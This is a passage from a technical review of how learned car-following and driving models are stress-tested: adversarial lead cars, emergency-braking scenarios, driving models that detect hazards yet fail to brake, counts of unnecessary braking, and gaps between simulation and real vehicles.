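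The adversary's successful drives showed that the imitation follower accelerated whenever the time gap exceeded 2 seconds, even if the lead car was already braking. For example, a follower travelling at 25 m/s, 60 metres behind a car travelling at 17 m/s, has a time gap of 2.4 seconds. It should slow down because it is closing at 8 m/s, but this follower would speed up. The adversary learned to slow down and speed up again until the follower was accelerating hard to catch up, then brake as hard as it could.

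A single phantom braking event would be much less dangerous to a car that keeps a 2-second gap. At 30 m/s that gap is 60 metres, and if the lead car brakes to 12 m/s and the follower brakes the same way 1.5 seconds later, 33 metres remain. The adversary had to draw the follower into a bad position before braking.

### Was the lead car's behaviour plausible?

Kuutti and colleagues limited the lead car's acceleration to 2 m/s² and its braking to 6 m/s², rates an ordinary car can reach on a dry road. They criticised an earlier study in which the adversarial car drove into the tested car from behind at high speed, because such a crash reveals little about the tested car. In their own setup, the only crash the adversarial lead car could cause was the follower running into it, which would normally be the follower's fault.

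The limits make each moment of the drive plausible, but not necessarily the whole drive. Repeatedly surging and braking, timed to the following car's acceleration, looks more like the work of a hostile driver than a faulty sensor. But dense traffic repeatedly speeds up and slows down too, so the flaw could matter even without an attacker.

The researchers also varied the road's friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1. At 0.4, a car can brake at only about 3.9 m/s². If the lead car could still brake at 6 m/s² regardless of friction, it had an unrealistic advantage over the follower in about a third of the friction settings.

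The collision counts also depend on how well each adversary learned. An adversary allowed to drive at 12 to 35 m/s caused fewer crashes than one limited to 12 to 30 m/s, even though it could do everything the limited one could. As with the attacks on left-turning drivers in the previous section, a better adversary would probably have caused more crashes. Each training run tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, which differed between runs, so a developer who trains only one adversary could miss a weakness.

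Handwritten car-following controllers are vulnerable too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) put an adversarial car in front of a line of cars with conventional adaptive cruise control. The adversary succeeded if two of the cars behind it crashed while it kept a safe distance itself. In 1,000 simulations, an RL adversary caused an average of 104 such failures, and a simpler search method that samples manoeuvres from a template caused 528. On a multi-lane motorway, the RL adversary did better, causing 155 failures compared with 118 for the sampling method.

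### Followers trained against hostile lead cars

The next step is to train the follower against such adversaries. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, started with the imitation follower and trained it at the same time as lead cars trained to make it crash, with a penalty to discourage it from straying far from its original driving. They then trained five new adversaries against each finished follower and also tested it behind ordinary traffic.

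| Training of the follower | Collisions with new adversaries, per 2,500 drives | Collisions in ordinary test | Average time gap in ordinary test (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 800 | 0 | 1.99 |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 21.08 |
| One fixed adversary | 2,490 | 55 | 3.30 |
| One learning adversary | 1,150 | 0 | 2.02 |
| 5 learning adversaries | 456 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 10 learning adversaries | 224 | 0 | 1.99 |
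| 25 learning adversaries | 78 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 50 learning adversaries | 320 | 0 | 1.99 |

The follower with no collisions is the least useful of the eight because it stayed an average of 585 metres behind the car ahead, an extreme case of the needless caution that the max-min formula can reward. The follower trained with the penalty against one fixed adversary had learned to handle only that adversary. It crashed into new adversaries in almost every drive, and it also crashed in ordinary traffic.

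Collisions fell by 90 percent when the follower trained against 25 adversaries that kept learning, and its following distance in ordinary traffic did not change. Training against 50 adversaries gave a worse result, probably because the total stayed at 2,500 training drives, so each adversary got only 50. The best follower still crashed in 3 percent of drives against new adversaries.

The ordinary test measured distances, relative speeds and collisions, but not how hard the follower braked. A follower that avoids hitting the car ahead by braking late and at full force would score well in this table but could still endanger the car behind it.

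Most of this evidence comes from simulation. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) mentions a physical experiment on a small-scale test track, in which a policy trained against an adversary outperformed one trained with random noise. That fits the 2021 result, although small test vehicles are very different from motorway traffic.

### Two emergency stops at city speed

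Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, used a scripted lead car instead of a learned one. They trained two followers with the same reward but different reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and SAC (soft actor-critic). In one simulated drive, the lead car braked to a standstill twice, at 6 m/s² and later at 5 m/s², while the followers could brake at no more than 4 m/s².

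Neither follower hit the lead car, and both stopped about 2 metres behind it. The DDPG follower braked more smoothly than the SAC follower, which kept a little more distance but fluctuated slightly in its braking. In ordinary driving behind recorded cars, the average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was 0.63 m/s³ for DDPG and 3.25 m/s³ for SAC.

Both followers also made the stop gentler for any car behind them. The lead car stopped completely, so they had to lose as much speed as it did, but they took longer to slow down.

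The distances involved make the result less surprising. The lead car was travelling at about 12.5 m/s before it first braked, and at that speed the reward favours a gap of about 21 metres. Braking at 6 m/s², the lead car needs 13 metres to stop. The follower therefore has about 34 metres in which to stop, and needs 19.5 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². It can react more than a second late and still avoid a collision, and the simulated followers could change their acceleration every 0.04 seconds.

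By the same calculation, a follower travelling at 30 m/s has only about 0.3 seconds to react. This isn't a design fault, because Kumar and colleagues designed the followers for city junctions with a speed limit of 15 m/s, but their success is little evidence of how they would perform on motorways.

It is also unclear how much the learned policies contributed to the results. A handwritten rule overrides the policy and brakes at 4 m/s² whenever the gap falls below a calculated safe distance. For a follower at its preferred gap, the published formula would trigger this rule about 0.1 seconds after the lead car started to brake at 6 m/s². Kumar and colleagues did not report the same test with the rule switched off.

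One scripted drive with two stops can reveal an obvious defect but not a rare one. The RL follower in the 2020 study crashed only about once in 3,000 drives, even with an adversary searching for its weaknesses.

### Random emergency braking in DriveZero

Recordings of real traffic contain few sudden stops by the car ahead, so an agent trained on these recordings gets little practice responding to them. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi published in September, adds such stops at random. Its RL agent, DriveRL, trains in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, each starting from a recorded scene.

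At the start of each world, every vehicle in a narrow corridor ahead of the ego vehicle has a 3 percent chance of being selected. The simulator updates five times a second, and at each update a selected vehicle has a 5 percent chance of starting to brake. It then slows at up to 10 m/s² until it stops, then resumes its normal behaviour.

The average wait is 1/0.05 = 20 updates, or four seconds, and half of the selected vehicles brake within three seconds. A training drive lasts 110 updates, or 22 seconds, and the chance that a selected vehicle brakes at some point during it is

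1 − 0.95¹¹⁰ ≈ 99.6%

Nearly every selected vehicle therefore brakes, but DriveRL can't learn to predict when. If every world had exactly one vehicle in the corridor, about 5,900 of the 196,608 worlds would contain a sudden stop. In the other 97 percent, the vehicle ahead would behave normally, which should keep the agent from treating every car as a threat. The driver described in the previous section, which was trained on rare attacks, benefited from a similar mix.

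These stops are harsher than those in the other studies. A deceleration of 10 m/s² is more than many cars achieve on a dry road, and most of the Teslas in NHTSA's complaints lost only 10 to 20 mph. But the braking vehicles act at random and don't adapt to DriveRL's weaknesses, so they would rarely produce the provoke-then-brake sequence that defeated the imitation follower.

*DriveZero* does not test the effect of the braking on its own. The closest evidence is a comparison of training runs in which DriveRL also controlled some of the surrounding cars. The Xiaomi team switched three disturbances on or off together: sudden braking, random errors in the vehicle's motion, and gaps in the agent's record of recent movements. The average benchmark score was 93.1 without the disturbances and 92.3 with them. In runs with additional data augmentation, the score was slightly higher with the disturbances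 (92.4) than without them (92.2). Such small differences could be due to chance. In addition, the benchmark's traffic consists of recorded cars and cars driven by a standard car-following model, so skill at handling sudden stops would hardly raise an agent's score.

The final Xiaomi planner, which uses only cameras, learns by copying DriveRL's driving. In one simulated scene where the car ahead brakes suddenly, it slows down in time, while a rival planner keeps its speed and hits the car. This is encouraging, but it is a single chosen example, and the random braking may not explain it. When DriveRL produced the driving examples, all the surrounding traffic followed the recordings, so none of the examples included an added emergency stop. The planner could only learn DriveRL's general behavior, such as keeping a safe gap.

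Xiaomi has also run DriveRL on a small fleet in real traffic and published a video of it on a crowded city road. The report gives no figures for how those cars respond to sudden braking.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test of learned car-following controllers studied how to smooth traffic rather than how cars handle emergency stops. In the week of 14 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities that includes UC Berkeley and Vanderbilt, sent 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the test ran for five days and used several controllers, some based on mathematical models and others on AI. Jang, Lee and Bayen (2024) describe the RL controllers in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* and call this the largest test of automated vehicles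 for smoothing traffic up to 2023.

In *From sim-to-real*, Vinitsky (2022) first trained controllers in a model of a Los Angeles motorway. Fuel economy improved sharply, but the simulated traffic waves were "very unrealistic". The researchers then recorded real drives on Interstate 24 and used them to build a simpler simulator, in which a lead car repeated a recorded drive, followed by the RL car and five simulated human drivers. This setup can reward the controller for its effect on the cars behind it, which a two-car test can't do.

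In a separate simulation, the RL car followed a lead car that started and stopped abruptly. On the road, a conventional controller, similar to the safety rule of Kumar and colleagues, filtered the network's output to keep the commanded speed safe. The car's braking therefore depended on the complete system, not just the network.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that simulations predicted notable fuel savings even if only a small share of cars were automated. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' own account, reports that in the field, energy use around the controlled cars appeared to be 15 to 20 percent lower and traffic waves were weaker.

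The example of five cars shows why smoother traffic uses less fuel. A car that slows from 30 to 17.6 m/s loses about six times as much kinetic energy as one that slows to 28.4 m/s, and its engine has to supply that energy again afterwards. Lower energy use is therefore indirect evidence that slowdowns shrank as they moved back through the traffic.

The predicted and measured effects are in the same direction, but their size is uncertain. Researchers cannot repeat the same rush hour without the automated cars, because demand, weather and accidents change from day to day. The saving of 15 to 20 percent also applies only to traffic near the controlled cars. The consortium tested several kinds of controller in the same week, so RL may not account for all of the saving.

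The road test did not show how these controllers would respond to a car ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² in response to a shadow. Rush-hour waves build up over many seconds, which gives a controller time to let its gap shrink and absorb part of the slowdown. A sudden stop gives it much less time, and the conventional safety controller might take over and brake hard. A car that damps ordinary waves could then pass the full effect of a phantom stop to the traffic behind it, or even amplify it.

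## Driving models that see a hazard and do not brake

To avoid a car that stops suddenly, a driving agent has to detect the hazard in its sensor data and change its plan in response. Researchers who examined these two steps separately in October and November 2026 found that recent driving models often detect the hazard but don't change their plan, so they fail to brake. Some of these researchers then made a model brake more readily and measured how much needless braking this added.

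### The same street with and without a pedestrian

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models. Four are vision-language-action models (VLAs): Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive. The other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, are world-action models, which start from a model trained to generate video.

The researchers took camera recordings of real drives and inserted a computer-rendered crossing pedestrian, standing pedestrian or stationary car into the car's path. On the recorded drive, the car's front bumper reached that spot 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later, so a plan that copies the human driver hits the object. The edit covers earlier frames as well as the current one and changes only the pixels of the object and its shadow. The set contains 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from an NVIDIA dataset, all at speeds between 5 and 40 km/h.

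Each model plans once for the original scene and once for the edited one. Call these plans y_O and y_E. The researchers score both in the edited scene, S_E:

ΔP = P(y_E; S_E) − P(y_O; S_E)

P is the percentage of plans that cause no at-fault collision and, on the NAVSIM scenes, also stay on drivable ground. The second term is the result the model would get if it did not react to the object, so ΔP measures only the effect of the reaction.

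A collision count alone can mislead here, because a plan can miss a car without reacting to it. On the NAVSIM scenes, 59 percent of Alpamayo 2's plans avoided a stationary car 2 seconds ahead. But 36 percent of its plans for the original street, without the car, would have avoided it too, mostly because they left the road or hit something else.

### Two seconds to stop

The table gives ΔP in percentage points for an object 2 seconds ahead, the easiest case.

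| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
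| SimWAM | NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 on the NVIDIA scenes with a standing pedestrian, where 62 percent of its plans were still unsafe. The Alpamayo models did worse on NAVSIM, partly because their input there had fewer camera views and longer gaps between frames than in training.

Two seconds is enough time to stop. A car that would reach the object in τ seconds at speed v has a distance of vτ, so it needs a deceleration of

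v² / (2vτ) = v / (2τ)

At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and τ = 2, stopping requires a deceleration of 2.8 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. At τ = 0.5, it requires 11.1 m/s², which is more than most tyres can deliver. Excluding the scenes in which no car could have stopped barely changed the results.

Many plans hardly changed. In 35 percent of cases with a crossing pedestrian, AutoVLA's two plans differed by less than 5 centimetres on average. When a collision still occurred, Alpamayo 1.5 lowered the speed at contact by up to 10 km/h, which would make a real impact less severe. AutoVLA, ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM lowered it by less than 2 km/h.

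The artificial look of the rendered objects can't explain the failures of ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM, which use a single camera frame. An ordinary object detector found 99.3 percent of the rendered objects, and the three models also failed when the obstacle was real. The researchers selected 308 real scenes with a stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead, and changed only the speed and past motion reported to the model, so that the car seemed to be approaching too fast. None of the three models' plans were safe with 1 second or less to spare, and at most 1 percent were safe with 1.5 seconds. With 2 seconds, 23 to 29 percent were safe.

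### Reasoning that does not reach the brake

The two Alpamayo models write a short passage of reasoning before they plan. When a pedestrian was inserted into the NVIDIA scenes, this text usually changed to an instruction to slow down or stop for the pedestrian. Most of the plans that followed still didn't include enough braking.

The clearest evidence that recognizing a hazard does not determine how much a model brakes comes from the tests with standing pedestrians. Alpamayo 1.5's text described the pedestrian as standing in the lane in 60 percent of cases, and Alpamayo 2's in 56 percent. But by the end of the four-second plan, Alpamayo 1.5 was 13.0 km/h slower than in its plan for the original scene, and Alpamayo 2 was only 7.7 km/h slower. Alpamayo 1.5's gain in safety was also more than twice as large.

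The explanation fits stationary cars less well, because part of the failure comes before the decision to brake. The inserted car was described as stationary in the reasoning in only 33 percent of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24 percent for Alpamayo 2. The most common plan in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was to keep its distance, as it would behind moving traffic.

Theodoridis and colleagues also replaced the reasoning while keeping the images. When the replacement was an instruction to come to an immediate full stop, Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans rose by 7 to 15 points, but more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, no replacement text changed the share by more than 2.6 points. In 300 ordinary scenes, hiding the reasoning from the part of the model that plans the path moved the plan by an average of 0.89 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.55 metres for Alpamayo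 2. Changing only the random noise from which planning starts had a similar effect, moving both models' plans by about 0.7 metres.

AutoVLA wrote the same generic passage for every scene in these tests. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that, on two datasets, deleting this model's reasoning or replacing it with filler changed its actions more than altering the driving content did. A plausible written explanation is therefore poor evidence that one of these models will brake.

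### Higher scores, weaker reactions

ReCogDrive and SimWAM each have a released version from every stage of training, so Theodoridis and colleagues could see how reactions changed during training. The table shows ΔP for objects 2 seconds ahead at speeds below 20 km/h and each version's NAVSIM driving score, which combines safety, progress and comfort on ordinary scenes.

| Model and stage | Driving score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
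|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, language model trained on driving | 84.1 | +2.4 | +5.0 | +10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, after imitation learning | 86.5 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, after RL | 90.8 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| SimWAM, after imitation learning | 90.3 | +0.5 | +2.1 | +6.1 |
| SimWAM, after RL | 91.9 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +4.1 |

Every step raised the driving score and weakened the reaction to every object. Some of the drops are small, and ReCogDrive's largest drop coincided with a change in the part of the model that outputs the plan, so training may not be the only cause. None of the versions reacted well, but choosing by driving score would have selected the one with the weakest reactions each time. Reactions probably weakened because emergencies are rare in the training scenes, so a model can raise its score by improving ordinary driving and lose few points by braking less.

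### A stopped car in simulation

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Matteo Cercola and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano, Stanford and NVIDIA examined the internals of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5. They used pairs of CARLA scenes identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. The share of the model's plans that passed through the space the obstacle occupied was 58.1 percent at six sites and 65.0 percent at six new ones.

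They also ran closed-loop tests in reconstructions of real drives, with a stationary car added 40 metres ahead. The model replanned as it approached, so it had many chances to correct a bad plan. It had a frontal collision in 19 of 24 scenes with the added car and in 6 without it. Some crashes therefore came from the simulation or the model rather than the added car, but the increase of 13 is large. When the car was 8 to 24 metres away, braking at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to avoid a collision.

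In a stricter test, the researchers made a car that was already driving ahead stop at a point it had passed in the recording, without adding anything to the scene. In the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the stopped car in 13. When the car ahead drove on, Alpamayo 1.5 never touched it.

To test whether the model had detected the hazard at all, Cercola and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on its internal representation of the images. The classifier distinguished CARLA scenes with an obstacle from otherwise identical scenes without one with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.998, meaning it scored a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one 99.8 percent of the time. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, the model's plans entered the obstacle's space. At 8 metres, most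 plans braked nearly to a standstill, but too late to avoid the obstacle.

However, the internal data are a much more reliable guide to whether a car is present than to whether it blocks the road. The classifier separated vehicles from empty road better than it separated stopped vehicles from moving ones, even after the researchers refitted it to the reconstructed real drives. Alpamayo's reasoning had the same weakness with the inserted cars in *ReactBench-AD*.

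The plans depended mainly on the car's own past motion. In 120 recorded drives, removing this history changed the planned progress along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This resembles the causal confusion of imitation-trained drivers. In another test, the researchers took a vehicle stopped 8 metres ahead and turned it sideways across the lane. The share of reasoning passages that called for a stop rose from 10 to 99 percent, but the planned distance increased by 0.41 metres.

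### Pushing a plan towards a stop

A late reaction could also mean that the model is unable to produce a plan with hard braking. To test this, Cercola and colleagues left its weights alone and intervened while it generated a plan. Alpamayo 1.5 starts from random noise and turns it into a path in small steps. The researchers added a correction to each step:

x_next = x + Δt · v(x) − η∇E(x)

Here x is the unfinished plan, Δt is the step size, and v(x) is the direction in which the model would change the plan. E(x) is a penalty that grows as the plan runs past a safe stopping point, and ∇E(x) is the direction in which this penalty rises fastest. Subtracting ∇E(x) pulls the plan back towards the stopping point, and η sets how strongly.

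The correction worked well when the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position. The share of plans that entered the obstacle's space fell from 58.1 to 14.5 percent, and all remaining cases were at 8 metres, where a car or truck left too little room to stop. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none. The model can therefore brake as much as necessary, but its own processing of the scene doesn't trigger enough braking.

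These tests provide little evidence about phantom braking, because the correction was always on and the car always had a reason to stop. The car stopped early, with a median smallest gap of 18 metres to the stopped car. The researchers also applied the correction to 273 recorded moments, most of which involved cars parked at the kerb that required no braking. The planned distance had been unrelated to the distance of the parked car, which is reasonable, but with the correction, plans became shorter the closer the parked car was. On an ordinary street, shortening a plan for a car parked at the kerb would usually be phantom braking, though Cercola and colleagues present the change as restored attention to obstacles.

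A usable system must decide for itself when to apply the correction. In one test, a detector that used the model's visual data triggered it in 71 percent of the scenes that needed it and in 11 percent of ordinary scenes. Letting a call for caution in the written reasoning trigger it too raised these figures to 87 and 18 percent. A better detector cut the share of plans that led to a collision at the new CARLA sites from 65.0 to 11.7 percent without shortening plans on empty roads, but the comparison included only 12 empty scenes. Stopped cars are also hard to tell from moving ones, and a system that can't tell them apart may brake behind normal traffic.

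### Training with harmless pedestrians

Theodoridis and colleagues changed the model itself. They first checked whether more RL could teach ReCogDrive to brake. In its RL method, the model proposes a group of plans for a scene, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the plans score the same, the model learns nothing. ReCogDrive proposed safe stops so rarely that RL had very little to reinforce. In 300 hazardous scenes with 32 plans each, only 26 percent of the groups contained any difference in score, and only 1.3 percent would have reinforced a safe plan.

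They therefore wrote the correct answers themselves. For each hazardous scene, the target plan follows the human driver's path but brakes at a constant rate of

a = min(v₀² / (2Δs), 8 m/s²)

where v₀ is the starting speed and Δs the distance to a point 1 metre before the object. A car at 8 m/s with 8 metres available would learn to brake at 4 m/s².

A model trained only on such scenes could learn to brake for any pedestrian in view, even one on the pavement, or for any rendered object, since these may look slightly different from the rest of the picture. The researchers therefore also made harmless scenes, with the same objects 4 metres to the side of the car's path. In these, the target was to drive on as the human driver had done. The final mix was equal parts hazardous scenes, harmless scenes and unedited recordings. Training took 276 steps and changed only the part of ReCogDrive that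 outputs the plan.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safety from reacting to the object, ΔP (points) | +0.5 | +41.4 |
| Change in speed at contact (km/h) | −0.3 | −9.9 |
| ΔP for animals, which were not in the training scenes (points) | +0.1 | +28.1 |
| Safe plans behind real stationary vehicles (%) | 6.8 | 54.2 |
| NAVSIM driving score | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Progress part of the driving score | 80.6 | 79.3 |

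The improvement extended to animals and real vehicles, so ReCogDrive had learned more than to brake for rendered pedestrians. It still produced an unsafe plan in almost half of the real scenes.

Retraining seems to have added little needless braking. In 0.9 percent of the original scenes, about 29 of 3,228, the retrained model planned to cover at least 20 percent less distance than before, and it never planned to brake harder than 4.5 m/s². Some of these shorter plans may have been appropriate. But the count excludes smaller reductions, such as a plan that is needlessly 15 percent shorter, and the drop in the progress score suggests that small slowdowns became more common.

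A rate of 0.9 percent could also matter more than it seems. If a car replanned twice a second and its errors were independent, it would produce a markedly shorter plan about once a minute. A single short plan would hardly slow the car, because the next would replace it half a second later. Several in a row would feel like phantom braking, but a test of separate moments can't show whether that happens.

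### What happens without the harmless examples

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Southeast University show how much harmless examples matter. They trained AutoVLA, ReCogDrive and LAW (a camera-based planner without a language model) on scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle on a reconstructed real street. Each scene has a control with the same parked vehicle and no pedestrian. After every round of training, the researchers generated more scenes of the kinds in which the model still failed.

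In the control scenes, they count a plan as unnecessary braking if its average speed over the first half second is more than 1 m/s below a rule-based expert driver's. They also measure progress, which is the planned distance as a share of the expert's. The table gives percentages from open-loop tests.

| Model | Plans without a collision | Unnecessary braking | Progress in control scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
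| AutoVLA, before | 26.1 | 0.0 | 75.1 |
| AutoVLA, after five rounds | 57.9 | 1.3 | 91.4 |
| ReCogDrive, before | 39.0 | 0.1 | 88.4 |
| ReCogDrive, after five rounds | 76.5 | 0.1 | 73.3 |
| LAW, before | 96.7 | 100.0 | 11.3 |
| LAW, after five rounds | 79.1 | 0.6 | 87.2 |
| ReCogDrive, after three rounds | 75.1 | 0.3 | 66.9 |
| ReCogDrive, trained without control scenes | 94.4 | 5.0 | 22.4 |

The untrained LAW had the fewest collisions of any model, but it avoided pedestrians by barely moving. ReCogDrive became more like it when the researchers left the control scenes out of its training. Its collisions nearly disappeared, but on an empty road it planned to cover less than a quarter of the expert's distance.

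The rate of unnecessary braking in that last row was only 5 percent because the measure covers just the first half second of each plan. Most of the lost distance must come from later braking, so progress is a much better measure of the problem.

Comparing models with an expert can also hide excess caution. The rule-based expert slows to 4 m/s (14 km/h) before every parked vehicle that could conceal a pedestrian, whether or not one appears. A model that does the same gets a perfect score, though a driver behind it might find the slowdown unnecessary. Luo and colleagues found that the VLAs improved mainly by slowing in advance. The share of cases in which the model clearly braked more in response to the pedestrian appearing rose only from 9 to 11.5 percent for AutoVLA and from 4.5 to 18.5 percent for ReCogDrive.

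Policies for robot arms also need ordinary examples in their training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, trained robot policies to hold still when they had begun a forbidden task. Policies trained only on holding still stopped reliably but failed at every permitted task. Policies also trained on examples of permitted tasks succeeded at 93 to 97 percent of permitted tasks and completed the forbidden task in at most 3.4 percent of attempts.

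Changing how a driving model reasons may also make it more cautious. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, counterfactual reasoning, in which a model considers alternatives to its planned action, consistently made decisions more conservative. Without control scenes, this added caution could easily look like better hazard recognition.

### Four ways to count unnecessary braking

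Two other studies from November 2026 count unnecessary braking in systems that brake by explicit rules. *Check Your Blind Spots* groups consecutive braking frames into episodes and calls an episode false if the scene required no braking at any point during the episode. Pan and colleagues count a brake command as false if the simulated encounter would have ended without a collision anyway.

| Study | Unit | Unnecessary braking |
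|---|---|---|
| Theodoridis and colleagues | Plans in original scenes | 0.9% at least a fifth shorter than before training |
| Luo and colleagues | Plans in control scenes | 0.1 to 1.3% after training |
| *Check Your Blind Spots* | Braking episodes in recorded drives | 29% on one dataset, 23% and 56% on two others |
| Pan and colleagues | Harmless simulated encounters | 1.1% with crossing traffic, 4 of 18 behind a braking car |

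These percentages are not comparable, because the first, second and fourth rows are shares of harmless situations and the third is a share of all braking. Suppose a car meets 1,000 crossing road users, 20 of whom are on a collision course. Pan and colleagues' monitor braked in 76 percent of avoidable crossing collisions, so it would brake for about 15 of the 20. At a false alarm rate of 1.1 percent, it would also brake for about 11 of the other 980. About 42 percent of its braking (11 of 26 cases) would therefore be unnecessary.

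The figure of 4 in 18 comes from too small a sample to be useful, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 48 percent. In its closed-loop CARLA test, *Check Your Blind Spots* counts unnecessary hard-braking events per drive, which is closer to what a passenger would notice. Its method caused 3.07 per drive, compared with 3.97 for the reference system. Both numbers would be intolerable in a real car, but the routes were chosen for situations that involve braking. None of the four studies gives a rate per kilometre or hour of ordinary driving.

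Braking that is necessary can still cause a crash. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a driving model with a separate emergency brake, tested in 150 closed-loop scenes. Without the brake, the model caused a collision in 35 of them. With it, another vehicle hit the car from behind in 11 of those 35 scenes. The car still caused a collision in 9, ended off course or short of its goal in 6, and got a full score in 9. The figure of 11 could be too high, because simulated drivers behind the car may react less well than human drivers, but a count of unnecessary braking would miss these crashes.

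### Better plans, worse driving

*ReactBench-AD* is an open-loop test. In a moving car, a weak first reaction might grow stronger with each new plan, so a 62 percent rate of unsafe plans does not mean that 62 percent of such encounters would end in a crash. Replanning did not keep Alpamayo 1.5 from failing in the stopped-car tests, but those used different scenes.

A model that improves in open-loop tests can get worse at avoiding collisions when it drives. Before training, AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 36 percent of the closed-loop drives run by Luo and colleagues. After the five rounds of training that more than doubled its share of collision-free plans, it hit the pedestrian in 75 percent. Distribution shift probably explains this, because the training had used views along the expert's path. Two further rounds with DAgger-style corrections reduced the rate to 12 percent. Progress in the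 control scenes was 92 percent, so the model had not achieved this by staying still.

The retrained ReCogDrive from *ReactBench-AD* has not been tested this way. It receives the car's recent motion as input, so a needless slowdown could sustain itself, as with the imitation-trained agents that stayed stopped. The 0.9 percent of its plans that were shorter could be harmless or could lead to full stops.

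Luo and colleagues also tested their own versions of ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The safety driver had to brake in 4 of 5 runs with the original model, 1 of 5 after open-loop training and 3 of 5 after additional closed-loop training. In simulation, the closed-loop version had been the best of the three. With five runs each, even the difference between 4 and 1 could be luck. If the original and open-loop versions were equally good, a difference at least that large in favour of the open-loop version would occur about one time in ten. None of the versions brought the car to a complete stop for the dummy, and none stopped needlessly in the five control runs without it.

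## Comparing failures in simulation with failures of real vehicles

A failure found in simulation transfers if a real vehicle would fail in the same situation. Luo and colleagues tested this for braking with a full-size car, but five runs per version were too few to establish whether the failures transfer. Most other comparisons concern steering, small cars or hidden road signs, so they provide only indirect evidence about phantom braking.

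### Four gaps between simulator and road

A simulated drive can differ from a real one in what the sensors deliver, how the vehicle responds to commands, how other road users behave, and which parts of the driving system are included. Any of these differences can cause phantom braking to occur in simulation but not on the road, or the reverse.

| Gap | How it could create phantom braking | How it could hide it |
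|---|---|---|
| Sensor appearance | A flaw in a rendered image resembles an obstacle | The renderer leaves out low sun, shadows or reflections |
| Vehicle dynamics and delay | The simulated brakes respond more sharply than real ones | The simulator leaves out delays that make a real car brake for too long |
| Other road users | Simulated drivers cut in more closely than people do | No simulated motorcyclist rides up close behind |
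| Rest of the driving system | The test has no tracker to filter out brief detector errors | The test leaves out the part that fails, as with the chip fault behind Tesla's 2021 recall |

Delay can make a car slow down too much. Suppose an agent brakes at 6 m/s² to slow the car by 3 m/s, and releases the brake when its speed reading has fallen by that amount. If the reading and the brakes together lag by 0.3 seconds, the car loses another 1.8 m/s, overshooting the target by 60 percent. A simulator that carries out commands instantly would not show this.

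The behaviour of other traffic can matter just as much. For example, the self-play policies that Distelzweig and colleagues tested did much better among copies of themselves than among replayed human drivers.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, call the mismatch in sensor data the perception gap and the mismatch in vehicle response the actuation gap. They ran hundreds of tests with a small car and its simulated copy, and found that the perception gap affected the car's driving more than the actuation gap did.

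### One street in Munich

A full-size car gave a similar result. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network that steers from a front camera while a separate controller holds the speed at 20 km/h. The network steered a Volkswagen Passat along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich three times without failing.

The researchers then rebuilt the street in CARLA and tested the network with two kinds of image. It failed all three runs with CARLA's own images, leaving the road twice and hitting a car once, but completed all three runs with images reconstructed from the real recording. The simulated street was the same in both cases, so the images caused the different results. However, all three failures came after 20 to 23 percent of the route, so they may reflect one difficult spot.

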